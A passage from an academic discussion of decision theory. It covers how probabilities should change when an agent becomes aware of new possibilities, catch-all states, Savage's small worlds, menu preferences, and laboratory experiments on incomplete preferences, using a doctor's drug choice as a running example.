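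Karni and Vierø derive the rule from preferences. Their main axiom requires that becoming aware of new states not change an agent's preference between two acts that have the same results as each other in all of those states. It resembles Savage's sure-thing principle. Suppose Leila values every dollar equally and is indifferent between a ticket that pays $40 if the drug works and one that pays $60 if it has no effect. At her original probabilities, each is worth $24. Neither pays anything if the patient loses his hearing, so the axiom requires her to remain indifferent after hearing her colleague's story. Then 40 × P⁺(cure) = 60 × P⁺(no effect), so the ratio of P⁺(cure) to P⁺(no effect) is still 1.5. Karni and Vierø also assume that her ranking of lotteries over the old outcomes stays the same and that her preferences are complete before and after the discovery.

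In their model, a state specifies the outcome every available act would have. With two drugs that can each cure or do nothing, there are four states. If Leila discovers a third outcome, there are nine. If she instead discovers a third drug, there are eight, because each of the original four splits in two depending on whether the third drug would work. The four old states keep their probabilities, and she only has to divide each probability between the two new states.

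A discovery can also connect things people already knew about. When the French were trying to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease but did not know that the bowls could help spread it. Karni and Vierø treat a state in which the bowls spread the disease as one the doctors could conceive of but gave a probability of zero, and they apply the same rule when the doctors learn that it is possible.

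The rule does not determine the 0.1. Karni and Vierø reply that the orthodox theory does not determine an agent's prior either, and that one can infer both from her preferences. This is a fair reply to a subjectivist, who already accepts that priors come from the agent. But it gives Leila no guidance on the number that matters most to her patient.

### When the ratios should change

A more serious objection is that keeping the ratios is sometimes wrong. Mahtani (2020) compares two cases in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*. In one, you are staying with Bob, who shares a flat with his landlord. You hear singing from the shower and consider Bob and the landlord equally likely to be the singer. Then you realize there may be another tenant. In the other, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You believe all such coins have a lion on the tails side, so you consider heads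 and a lion equally likely. Then you learn that some have Stonehenge there instead. Suppose you give the new possibility a probability of 0.2 in each case.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, another tenant 0.2 |
| Coin | heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

The landlord and Bob should remain equally likely, so the probability that the singer is a tenant rises from 0.5 to 0.6. But learning about Stonehenge gives you no reason to think the coin is biased towards tails. The probability of heads should stay at 0.5, and the whole 0.2 should come from the probability of the lion. If you kept the old ratio of heads to lions, you would reduce the probability of heads to 0.4.

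Before the discoveries, the two cases have the same structure. Each has two states, each with a probability of 0.5, and a broader description ("a tenant", "tails") that you believe picks out just one of them. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule could give the right answer in both cases.

Either update could be right for Leila. If her numbers came from a trial in which 60% of patients recovered, and she assumed that the drug had no effect on the others, then any patients who lost their hearing were among the remaining 40%. Her new probabilities should be 0.6 for a cure, 0.3 for no effect and 0.1 for hearing loss. But if the trial counted only patients who finished the course, and those who lost their hearing dropped out, the reported ratio of three to two still holds among the rest. She should then assign 0.54 to a cure and 0.36 to no effect. Her original probabilities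 were the same in both cases, so she has to remember where they came from to choose the right update.

Mahtani's explanation is that people have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. You will be only mildly surprised to learn that Bob's flat has another tenant if this is your first visit and it looks like communal housing. You will be astonished if you have often stayed there and thought you knew the household well, even though in both cases you had consciously considered only Bob and the landlord. If you had some degree of belief in another tenant all along, ordinary updating could explain your reaction. The explanation is plausible for tenants and coins, and perhaps for hearing loss, since doctors know that drugs have side effects. It is much less plausible for possibilities that require a new concept, and Mahtani does not claim to explain those.

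### Old evidence and new explanations

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, give examples in which a new possibility changes how well the old ones explain the evidence. In one, you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and you become convinced they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. An affair should now seem less likely than before, relative to their being warm friends.

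Suppose you began with a probability of 0.1 for an affair and 0.9 for friendship. You put the probability of a secret visit at 0.5 if there was an affair and at only 0.01 if they were friends, because you could think of hardly any reason for friends to meet secretly. After seeing the visit, your probability of an affair was 0.05/0.059, or about 0.85. Once you think of the party, you raise the probability of a secret visit between friends to 0.1, and the probability of an affair falls to 0.05/0.14, or about 0.36. The evidence is the same, but you had misjudged it because your list of explanations was too short.

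Steele and Stefánsson find the same pattern in science. Nineteenth-century physicists had not thought of special relativity, and becoming aware of it changed their relative confidence in different claims about the speed of light. Relative confidence can also change when a discovery only divides the old states more finely. In another example, you know that the cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. It then occurs to you that the language may be easy or difficult. You think the owner is simple-minded and would choose a film with easy language, and you associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely.

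One defense of the rule is that "they are having an affair" expresses a different proposition once you have thought of the party, so the ratios between the probabilities of the old propositions haven't changed. Steele and Stefánsson consider this ad hoc, and the rule would then constrain very little, since any discovery could turn old propositions into new ones. Another defense is that you are only correcting sloppy reasoning. This is somewhat plausible in the cinema example, where you already knew what the owner was like. But you had not considered that the language could be easy or difficult, and you couldn't have drawn the conclusion without considering it.

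Defenders can also divide the change into two steps. First your awareness grows while the ratios stay the same, and then you learn something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing would prompt the learning in the second step. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) instead has the agent first revise her view of what the possibilities are, and only then extend her beliefs to the new ones. He argues that Mahtani's cases show that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second. This seems right about Leila, who must work out whether some of the patients she had put under "no effect" had lost their hearing.

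Steele and Stefánsson allow that the rule may be defensible in Karni and Vierø's own setting, where new states are always incompatible with the old ones. Leila's trial suggests that it is not defensible even there. Hearing loss is incompatible with both of her original states, but if its probability of 0.1 comes entirely from "no effect", her $40 ticket on a cure is still worth $24 while her $60 ticket on no effect is worth only $18. She now prefers the first, with good reason, and this violates the main axiom. A discovery may even eliminate an old state, and Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the rule to allow for this.

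Keeping the ratios is therefore a sensible default when the discovery has no bearing on which of the old states is more likely, but rationality does not require it. Pettigrew observes in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* that epistemologists have many arguments for their account of how to respond to new evidence, but no satisfactory account of how to respond to new possibilities.

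### A state for everything else

A subjectivist can avoid the problem by making sure the list is always complete. Leila could have started with three states: a cure, no effect, and "something not on the list". Philosophers call the last state a catch-all. If it has a probability of 0.1, her colleague's story divides that state instead of adding a new one. She might give 0.04 to hearing loss and leave 0.06 for everything she still hasn't thought of. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that orthodox Bayesianism needs no amendment and is well suited to treating awareness growth this way, as a refinement of possibilities the agent already had.

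Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all always makes sense. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, they argue that to understand "all the other ways the world might be", an agent would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities, which she lacks. They are more willing to accept a subjective catch-all, which stands only for possibilities the agent suspects she has left out. But they wouldn't include one in every model, because some people don't realize that they are unaware of anything.

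A subjective catch-all is enough for Leila. She can write down her list and check in a month whether what happened is on it. Anyone could settle a bet on this, so we can find her probability as we found Ann's probability of rain. If 5 of the last 50 new drugs had an effect that nobody had listed, and she regards new drugs as exchangeable, she can learn from that frequency as Ann learned from rainy days.

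Updating on other evidence is harder. If a blood test comes back abnormal, Bayes' rule requires her to say how likely that result would be in each state. She can do this for a cure, but hardly for the state in which something happens that she has not thought of.

### The value of an unknown outcome

Choosing with a catch-all raises another difficulty, because expected utility also requires a value for what happens in that state. Suppose a cure is worth 10 to Leila and no effect is worth 0. The unlisted outcome might be a pleasant surprise as good as a cure, or it might be the patient's death, which she puts at −100. If x is its value, the drug's expected utility is

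0.54 × 10 + 0.36 × 0 + 0.1 × x = 5.4 + 0.1x.

This is −4.6 if x is −100 and 6.4 if x is 10. An older remedy would certainly relieve the patient's symptoms, and is worth 2. The drug is better than the remedy if x is above −34 and worse if x is below that. If Leila has no basis for choosing a value of x, she cannot rank the two treatments.

Leila has the precise beliefs that subjectivists require, with one probability for each of the three states, but her preferences are still incomplete. Her preferences fit the model that Clara used for the two boxes, which has one prior and several utility functions. All of Leila's utility functions assign 10 to a cure and 0 to no effect, but they assign different values to the unlisted outcome.

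As with the earlier gaps, raising the value of the remedy from 2 to 2.1 does not close this one. But if a pharmacy offers the same drug with an added benefit worth 0.1 in every state, Leila prefers that offer to the drug alone, even though its range of −4.5 to 6.5 overlaps almost entirely with the original range. Whatever x is, it is the same for both offers, so the improved one is better on every function.

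How much the unknown value matters depends on the probability of the catch-all. In this table, a cure and no effect split the remaining probability three to two.

| Probability of the catch-all | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility | Compared with a sure 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −4.6 | 6.4 | unranked |
| 0.05 | 0.7 | 6.2 | unranked |
| 0.03 | 2.82 | 6.12 | drug preferred |
| 0.01 | 4.94 | 6.04 | drug preferred |

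Leila prefers the drug once the probability of a surprise falls below about 3.8%, so more testing can settle her choice even if she never learns what the surprise would have been.

Karni and Vierø (2016) do give such outcomes a definite utility. In their model, we can infer from an agent's choices how likely she thinks she is to discover an unknown consequence and how much utility she assigns to consequences that she cannot imagine and that may not exist. The model represents someone whose preferences are already complete, so it does not help Leila complete hers. If she had to choose and took the remedy, we could describe her as valuing the unlisted outcome at −34 or less, but she might have made no such judgement.

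The best subjectivist reply is that Leila can form expectations about surprises in general. Suppose that nine out of ten unlisted effects of past drugs were mild, with a value of −2, and the rest were severe, with a value of −50. The expected value of a surprise is then 0.9 × −2 + 0.1 × −50 = −6.8, so the drug is worth 4.72 and she should prescribe it. This reply turns a question about value into one about probability, which subjectivists know how to answer. It is persuasive where there is a long record of similar surprises, as there may be for ordinary drugs.

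It is less persuasive for something really new, where even the lower limit of −100 may be in doubt. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a conservationist who must decide whether to release a moth to eat prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She considers that the moth might fail to eat the cactus, but not that it might eat native plants and become a pest itself. (In Australia in the 1920s, the moth destroyed the cactus, but some other such introductions ended badly.) It is harder to put a limit on the damage a new species could do than on the harm a drug could do to one patient.

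Leila's gap also has a different source from Irene's. Irene could not rank the two careers even though she knew what both would be like, whereas Leila might easily rank hearing loss against the older remedy once someone described the side effect to her.

### Savage's small worlds

Savage did not claim that his theory applied to everything. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2018) quotes his definition of a state as a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". Taken literally, the definition would require Leila to list everything that could ever matter to her patient. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". His theory follows the first, since the agent compares complete plans in advance. But he called it ridiculous to choose one plan for a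 whole lifetime, and thought nobody could even play chess or plan a picnic this way.

He therefore restricted the theory to "small worlds", descriptions that leave out most distinctions. In Leila's small world, "cure" is a single outcome worth 10, but in a larger world it is a gamble, because what a cure is worth depends on how the patient's life goes afterwards. Savage saw that an agent's preferences in a small world could satisfy all his axioms and still yield different probabilities from those she would have in a more detailed one. He thought people were unlikely to be misled in this way, but admitted that he had no practical test for whether a small world was adequate.

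The game theorist Ken Binmore uses this restriction against those who, like de Finetti, express all uncertainty as subjective probability. In *Rational Decisions* (2009), he accepts Savage's theory for small worlds and rejects what he calls Bayesianism, the view that it applies everywhere. His argument concerns why anyone should want to be consistent. In a small world, an agent can work out in advance how every possible piece of evidence would change her beliefs, and adjust her prior until she is content with all the results. Updating then only carries out what she has already thought through. In a large world she cannot do this, because the evidence may reveal something her model left out. She would then have no good reason to stay consistent with a model she knows to be wrong.

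A subjectivist can answer that every actual decision uses a small world, and that Leila must do the best she can with the list she has. Adding a catch-all gives her a slightly larger small world, which still obeys the axioms. This is a good defence of using probabilities in practice, but it concedes a good deal to Binmore. The justification now depends on whether the list is adequate, and coherence cannot show that. Leila's original 0.6 and 0.4 were coherent, and no bookmaker could have exploited them unless he knew about the side effect. Svetlova and van Elst (2014), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics*, similarly argue that Savage's framework has no place for a real surprise, because it assumes that the list of states is complete.

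### Keeping options open

Some theorists start without a list of states. The economist David Kreps, for example, started from choices between menus. An agent chooses a menu now and an item from it later, and her preferences between menus show what she expects to want.

Suppose Leila must decide whether her clinic will stock drug A, drug B or both. If she knew that she would always prescribe A, stocking both would be no better than stocking A alone. If she strictly prefers stocking both to stocking either one alone, she must think that her ranking of the drugs could change, even if she cannot say what would change it.

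In a theorem from 1979, Kreps assumed that preferences between menus are complete and transitive and added two conditions. First, a larger menu is always at least as good as a smaller one that it includes. Second, if adding some items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them brings no benefit when the menu also contains other things. With a finite set of items, preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a set of states S and a utility U(a, s) for each item a in each state s such that the agent ranks menus by

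V(menu) = Σ (the highest U(a, s) of any a on the menu), summed over the states s in S.

| Derived state | Drug A only | Drug B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| s₂ | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Value of the menu | 6 | 5 | 11 |

The states s₁ and s₂ represent Leila's preference for flexibility and were not given to her. Each stands for a way she might later rank the drugs. Kreps returned to the idea in 1992 to model people who cannot list everything that might happen.

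The theorem does not determine the probabilities of the states, because doubling the probability of s₁ and halving all its utilities would leave the value of every menu unchanged. It also represents Leila as if she had a complete list of her possible future rankings, much like someone who has foreseen everything. So the theorem explains how a preference for flexibility can reveal that someone expects surprises, but it is less clear that it captures what it is like not to foresee them.

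Being able to stop a treatment can also make it comparable with the alternative. Suppose Leila can start with a low dose and stop the drug at the first sign of anything unusual, and is confident that this would limit the harm to −20. If the catch-all state has probability 0.1, the drug is now worth between 3.4 and 6.4. She prefers it to the remedy, although she has learned nothing about the unlisted outcome. If the damage came suddenly and was permanent, being able to stop would be worth much less.

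### Deriving the states from choices among programs

Blume and colleagues go further than Kreps. They object that people describe real decisions in terms such as "buy 100 shares of IBM", not as a table of states and outcomes. Someone has to construct the table, and an analyst's table may not match how the agent thinks.

In their theory, the objects of choice are simple computer programs. The agent has a few basic actions, such as "prescribe the drug" and "prescribe the remedy", and a few tests, which are statements that may be true or false. She can combine them into instructions of the form "if t then a, else b". For example, Leila might choose "if the blood test is abnormal, then prescribe the remedy, else prescribe the drug". Instructions can contain other instructions, so she can describe complicated plans.

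The theory starts with her preferences among these programs. The main axiom is a cancellation condition, similar to the one that Alon and Lehrer apply to lists of events. Take these two lists:

- "if t then a, else b" and "if t then b, else a"
- "a" and "b"

Each list leads to one a and one b, whether or not t is true. So if Leila considers "if t then a, else b" at least as good as "a", she must consider "b" at least as good as "if t then b, else a". Both judgements mean that she considers b at least as good as a when t is false.

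If her preferences satisfy the axioms, there are states, outcomes, a probability function and a utility function such that she prefers one program to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Each test corresponds to the set of states in which it is true, and each program assigns an outcome to every state. The states and outcomes are now as subjective as the probabilities. They are also not unique, since many tables can represent the same preferences.

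Because programs are made of words, the theory can allow for people who react differently to two descriptions of the same facts. Blume and colleagues discuss an experiment by Barbara McNeil and others on treatments for lung cancer. One group read how many patients out of 100 would survive surgery or radiation therapy, and another read equivalent figures for how many would die. In the first group 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% in the second. Someone who has not noticed that "90 live" and "10 die" mean the same thing treats them as separate tests, and need not violate any axiom by responding to them differently. If she has noticed, the model can include the equivalence in her theory of the world.

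This approach does not specify how Leila should revise her beliefs when she first learns about hearing loss. She would need a new test, "the patient's hearing has got worse", and a new set of programs that use it. In a revised version of the paper, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) mention that adding tests could model a change in an agent's view of the world, but they do not pursue this.

They allow for gaps in preferences because they consider it absurd to assume that someone facing a complex problem could state a complete preference relation over all the alternatives. The number of possible programs grows very quickly with the number of tests. Representing incomplete preferences requires a set of probabilities and a set of utility functions instead of one of each, though often one of the two sets can have a single member. The states also depend on which preferences are missing, because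 the tests alone may not provide enough detail to represent a gap.

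## Laboratory choices with an option not to rank

Whether people have preference gaps even in simple problems is a question for experiments, but a hard one, because a subject who has to choose always chooses something, as Nora would on her free Saturday. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, notes that an observer who assumes completeness can infer preferences directly from choices. But Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2004), in *Are preferences incomplete?*, point out that choices cannot reveal a gap directly.

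Experimenters have let subjects postpone a decision, leave it to a random device, or report that they have no ranking. Each method requires an assumption about how undecided people behave.

### Paying to postpone

In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) offered subjects choices between a gamble and a sure sum. Subjects could decide at once or, at a small cost, postpone the choice to a later session.

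Suppose the sure sum is €8 and postponing costs ten cents. Someone who prefers the €8 should take it now, since waiting only costs her money. Someone who is indifferent should not wait either, because she would be just as happy with either option today. So a subject who pays to wait seems neither to prefer one option nor to rank them as equal. Danan and Ziegelmeyer found that preferences were "significantly incomplete", and that their findings about risk aversion still held when they allowed for incompleteness.

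The inference assumes that undecided people want to keep their options open, as Leila did when she wanted her clinic to stock both drugs. But people with complete preferences may want this too. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, point out that subjects may postpone because their preferences are unstable or because they want time to learn more about the options. Conversely, an undecided subject may just pick something to get the decision over with. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde, in *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences*, designed an experiment around the hypothesis that a person's attitude to having a choice depends on whether the options are incomparable and on when she can resolve the incomparability. Paying to postpone is therefore good evidence that a subject is not indifferent, but weaker evidence that her preferences are incomplete.

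Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, also let their 308 subjects avoid a choice between lotteries at a small expected cost. They rarely did so, and mainly when the lotteries were complicated or none was clearly the best.

### Leaving the choice to a random device

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, used urns like Maya's. Each subject picked a winning colour, red or black, and then made 21 choices, listed in rows, between a known urn and an unknown one. The known urn had 100 winning balls in the first row, 95 in the next, and so on down to none. The unknown urn always had 100 balls in a mixture that a colleague had chosen in secret. A winning ball from either urn paid €15. In each row, subjects could choose an urn or tick "I am indifferent between the two urns",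 in which case a fair random device chose for them. At the end, the experimenters drew one row at random and paid subjects according to their choice in it.

This design can distinguish a gap in someone's ranking from a tie, despite the label on the middle option. Each step up the list adds five winning balls to the known urn, a small improvement like the raises in Irene's legal salary. Someone who gives the unknown urn a single value can be indifferent in at most one row. But if their priors range from 0.33 to 0.47, they cannot rank the urns when the known one has 35, 40 or 45 winning balls, and may use the device in all three rows.

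Cettolin and Riedl ran three versions of the experiment with different students at Maastricht University.

| Alternative to the known urn | Subjects analysed | Used the device more than once |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown urn, prize €15 | 35 | 48% |
| A sure €7.50 | 40 | 10% |
| Unknown urn, prize €20 | 38 | about 60% |

If subjects ticked the middle option carelessly, or because they did not bother to weigh small differences, they should have ticked it about as often in the version with the sure payment. They ticked it much less often there. In the version with the larger prize, the unknown urn pays €20. If each euro is worth the same to the person with priors from 0.33 to 0.47, this prize should move her undecided rows up to those with 45 to 60 winning balls. Subjects did tick the middle option significantly more often at 55 and 60 balls. Overall, they ticked it 2.6 times on average, up from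 2.1, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The samples are small, partly because Cettolin and Riedl excluded subjects who made a plain mistake in the first or last row, such as choosing the unknown urn over a certain win. In the first version, this removed 20 of 55 subjects. The results were similar when they included everyone, but the mistakes suggest that many subjects were confused or not paying attention.

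A more serious problem is that some people may like randomising. Someone who follows maxmin has no reason to mix a known urn with an unknown one, because the mixture is worth the average of the two. But as Halevy and colleagues point out, more general theories of ambiguity aversion allow someone with complete preferences to want the mixture. Cettolin and Riedl's published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), therefore also measured how much subjects would pay to randomise, on the assumption that someone with complete preferences who wants the mixture would pay something for it. About half of the subjects behaved as a generalisation of Bewley's theory predicts. The test is useful, but it could misclassify someone who likes randomising too little to pay for it.

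People also randomise when the options themselves involve no odds. In Qiu's *Completing incomplete preferences* (2019), subjects set the probabilities of receiving €20 in a month or an immediate payment of €11 to €20. Most chose a mixture for at least two of the immediate payments. Qiu explains this with a model in which people have several utility functions and dislike disagreement between them.

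### A test that allows for a liking for mixtures

Halevy and colleagues designed a test that can rule out this liking in some cases. Their subjects bet on which of two shapes, left or right, is larger. For each bet, a subject also reports the lowest known chance of the same prize that she would take instead. She may give a range, and for any known chance within it, she gets either the bet or the known chance with equal probability.

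Suppose someone reports a range of 0.45 to 0.55 for both bets. When the known chance is 0.54, she then mixes it with the bet on the left shape instead of taking it outright, and she does the same with the bet on the right shape. If her preferences are complete, each mixture must be at least as good to her as the known chance. If she also likes mixing, an even mixture of the two mixtures must be at least as good as well. But one of the bets must win, so the combined mixture gives her a chance of

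0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.52.

She would have to consider a 0.52 chance of the prize at least as good as a 0.54 chance. Complete preferences with a liking for mixtures therefore cannot explain her answers, but incomplete preferences can.

Many of the choices in the experiment fitted a single subjective probability. Almost all the others were inconsistent with common models that use several priors and complete preferences, and many were inconsistent with a much wider class of complete preferences. Subjects also tended to take longer when they reported ranges, which suggests they were not answering carelessly.

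### Reporting that one has no ranking

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) recruited 639 Americans online and paid each $5, with a one in ten chance of a bonus that depended on their answers. Each gamble's payoff depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day, three days later, would be a verb. Subjects compared 25 gambles with each of two reference gambles, one paying $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and the other paying $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. For each pair, they could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. They also answered the same 50 questions in a version where they had to rank one gamble higher.

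The experimenters told subjects that an algorithm would learn from their answers, ignore any question marked "I don't know", and predict which of two other gambles they would prefer. A subject who got a bonus for this part received the gamble the algorithm predicted she would prefer. She therefore had a reason to answer when she knew her ranking and to choose "I don't know" when she didn't, since a guess could make the prediction worse. If the experimenters had paid subjects for these answers directly, they would have needed a rule for what happens after "I don't know", and subjects might have liked or disliked the rule itself.

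About 39% of subjects said at least once that they did not know, but it was the answer in only about 3% of all comparisons. Those who gave it did so an average of 3.3 times in 50, and nobody gave it more than 17 times. The pooled sample includes Nielsen and Rigotti's own replication, in which 382 new subjects gave results statistically indistinguishable from those of the first 119.

Halevy and colleagues object that the payment scheme does not guarantee that honest answers are best, and that a subject who wants to randomise cannot teach the algorithm this. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that subjects could manipulate the scheme in theory, but they found no sign that any did. Answers under two very different algorithms were statistically indistinguishable. However, when they explained one algorithm to every subject in technical detail, 31% reported a gap, compared with 41% without the explanation.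 This difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that the exact percentage should not carry much weight.

Subjects may also have answered "I don't know" to avoid effort. Response times are slight evidence against this, since subjects took 10.5 seconds on average to give this answer and 8.8 seconds to state a strict preference.

### Did subjects know a gap from a tie?

When a gamble was compared with itself, 93% of subjects called the two the same and fewer than 1% said they did not know. Nielsen and Rigotti then hid some of the payoffs from 200 new subjects. When the same unknown sum appeared in two otherwise identical gambles, 93% again reported a tie. When the unknown sums could differ, 36% said they did not know. About half said so when the payoffs were complicated formulas with unknown terms, and 76% gave that answer at least once in this version. So most people seem to understand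 the "no ranking" option and are willing to use it.

Subjects tended to report ties between gambles with similar payoffs and to leave gambles unranked when their payoffs were further apart, as one would expect if people find small trade-offs easier than large ones.

Another of Nielsen and Rigotti's checks is less helpful here because it does not distinguish an inability to rank from a tie, though it shows that people's answers are fairly coherent. If a subject cannot rank a gamble against the reference, she should not rank the reference above anything that pays more than that gamble in both states. When subjects had a strict preference between the reference and such a better gamble, they preferred the better gamble 87% of the time. The figure was 89% when they had called the original gamble and the reference a tie.

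Some subjects seem to have confused ties with gaps, probably saying "exactly the same" when they meant "too close to call". Subjects reported ties in 4.5% of comparisons between different gambles and gaps in only 2% to 3%, although exact ties should be rare. Improving one of the gambles by a few cents and asking again would help to distinguish ties from gaps, as the rows of urns did for Cettolin and Riedl.

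### Tastes or beliefs?

A subject might be unable to rank Nielsen and Rigotti's two reference gambles because she is unsure either how likely a verb is or how much risk to accept. In this illustration, the first two rows use one utility function with two priors, and the last two use one probability with two utility functions.

| Probability of a verb | Utility of x dollars | $14, or $2 for a verb | $9, or $11 for a verb |
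|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | x | 10.40 | 9.60 |
| 0.4 | x | 9.20 | 9.80 |
| 1/3 | x | 10.00 | 9.67 |
| 1/3 | log x | 1.99 | 2.26 |

To find out which source matters more, Nielsen and Rigotti asked subjects whether they were certain of their probability of a verb. Of the 47% who were not certain, 43% reported a gap in their preferences, compared with 36% of those who were. Subjects who gave wider probability ranges were no more likely to report gaps. About 300 new subjects then faced the same gambles with a known probability of one third or one half, and 37% reported a gap, almost the same share as before. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that the gaps come mainly from imprecise tastes.

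Gaps that remain when the odds are known count against the view, as in Bewley's model, that all gaps come from beliefs. But they need not come from tastes, because some people may just find the gambles hard to work out. Gaps became much more common when the payoffs were given as convoluted formulas, although nobody's taste for money or risk had changed. Beliefs also seem to matter a little. Among subjects who put the probability of a verb near one half, those who were uncertain about it reported gaps in 3% of comparisons, compared with 2% for those who knew the odds and were certain of them. There was no such difference for beliefs near one third.

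Cettolin and Riedl's results instead suggest imprecise beliefs. In their first version, both urns paid €15 or nothing. Everyone prefers €15 to nothing, so an agent with one probability and several utility functions could have ranked the urns in every row. Yet about half of the subjects used the device more than once. The version with a sure €7.50 could have revealed imprecise tastes. Someone with both x and √x as utility functions could not have ranked the urn against the sure payment when it had 55, 60, 65 or 70 winning balls. Hardly anyone behaved like this. Halevy and colleagues also used a single prize, and their evidence of gaps concerns beliefs too.

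For some people choosing between gambles with different prizes, Nielsen and Rigotti's results support the model with one probability and several utilities, but that model does not fit many of the people who bet on unknown urns or shapes. Because these experiments involved different people, each person may still be indecisive only in her tastes or only in her beliefs. The separate measures that Karni and Vierø propose could help settle this.

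### Does almost everyone have gaps?

Nielsen and Rigotti also compared subjects' free answers with their forced ones. In 14% of the cases where subjects had freely stated a strict preference, they chose the other gamble when forced. If each reversal reflects a gap the subject was unaware of, then 98% of subjects had at least one gap, reported or unreported.

This figure is much weaker evidence than the 39%. Each subject ranked 48 pairs of different gambles twice, and a single reversal was enough to count. If someone had strict preferences about 45 of these pairs and made mistakes 5% of the time, her chance of at least one reversal would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90%. Subjects clearly did make mistakes. When one gamble paid more than the other whatever the word was, they failed to report a strict preference for it 11% of the time, although nobody has a good reason to be undecided in that case.

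Nielsen and Rigotti's best evidence that reversals reflect gaps in people's rankings is that more people reversed their choices on the questions where more people reported having no ranking. The correlations were 0.83 and 0.80 for the two reference gambles. But people also make more mistakes on hard questions, so noise could produce the same pattern. And subjects who reported gaps were no more likely to reverse a choice than those who didn't.

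Learning and real ties could explain some reversals too. Dohmen and Gerasimou showed subjects the same 15 menus five times without feedback. By the last round, 57.5% chose as if maximising a utility function without ties, nearly twice as many as in the first. About a quarter were consistent with utility maximisation throughout, and about half of these revealed at least one tie between different lotteries.

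Forcing people to choose seems to make them less consistent. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, 4.0% of forced choices violated transitivity, compared with 3.3% of free answers, including ties. Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues had found a similar effect with headsets. Choices were more coherent when subjects could pay a little to defer them than when they had to choose, and 35% of those who could defer did so at least once.

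### What people do and what they ought to do

We can't tell from these percentages whether rationality requires complete preferences. Even if everyone had gaps in their preferences, completeness could still be an ideal that people fall short of, just as they make mistakes in arithmetic. It could also be reasonable for Irene to have a gap about her career even if nobody had one about small sums of money.

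A more relevant question is whether people keep their gaps after thinking about them, which is how Savage wanted to test his axioms. Dohmen and Gerasimou's subjects became more consistent with practice, but they avoided choices about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is some evidence that avoiding a choice is not just a beginner's mistake, though people may avoid choices for other reasons.

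Cettolin and Riedl discuss the rationality of their subjects' choices using a distinction from Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues. A choice is objectively rational if the person could convince others that she is right to make it, and subjectively rational if others could not convince her that she is wrong. If one urn is better under some of a subject's priors and worse under others, she cannot prove that either urn is better, but nobody can convince her that she is wrong to leave the choice to a random device.

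Nielsen and Rigotti focus more on what other people should infer from a choice. If someone says she cannot rank two insurance policies and then picks one because she has to, an adviser should not take this as evidence that the policy she picked is better for her. The adviser also needs to know why she is undecided. Information about her chance of falling ill may help if she is unsure of the odds, but it won't if she doesn't know how much risk she is willing to take.
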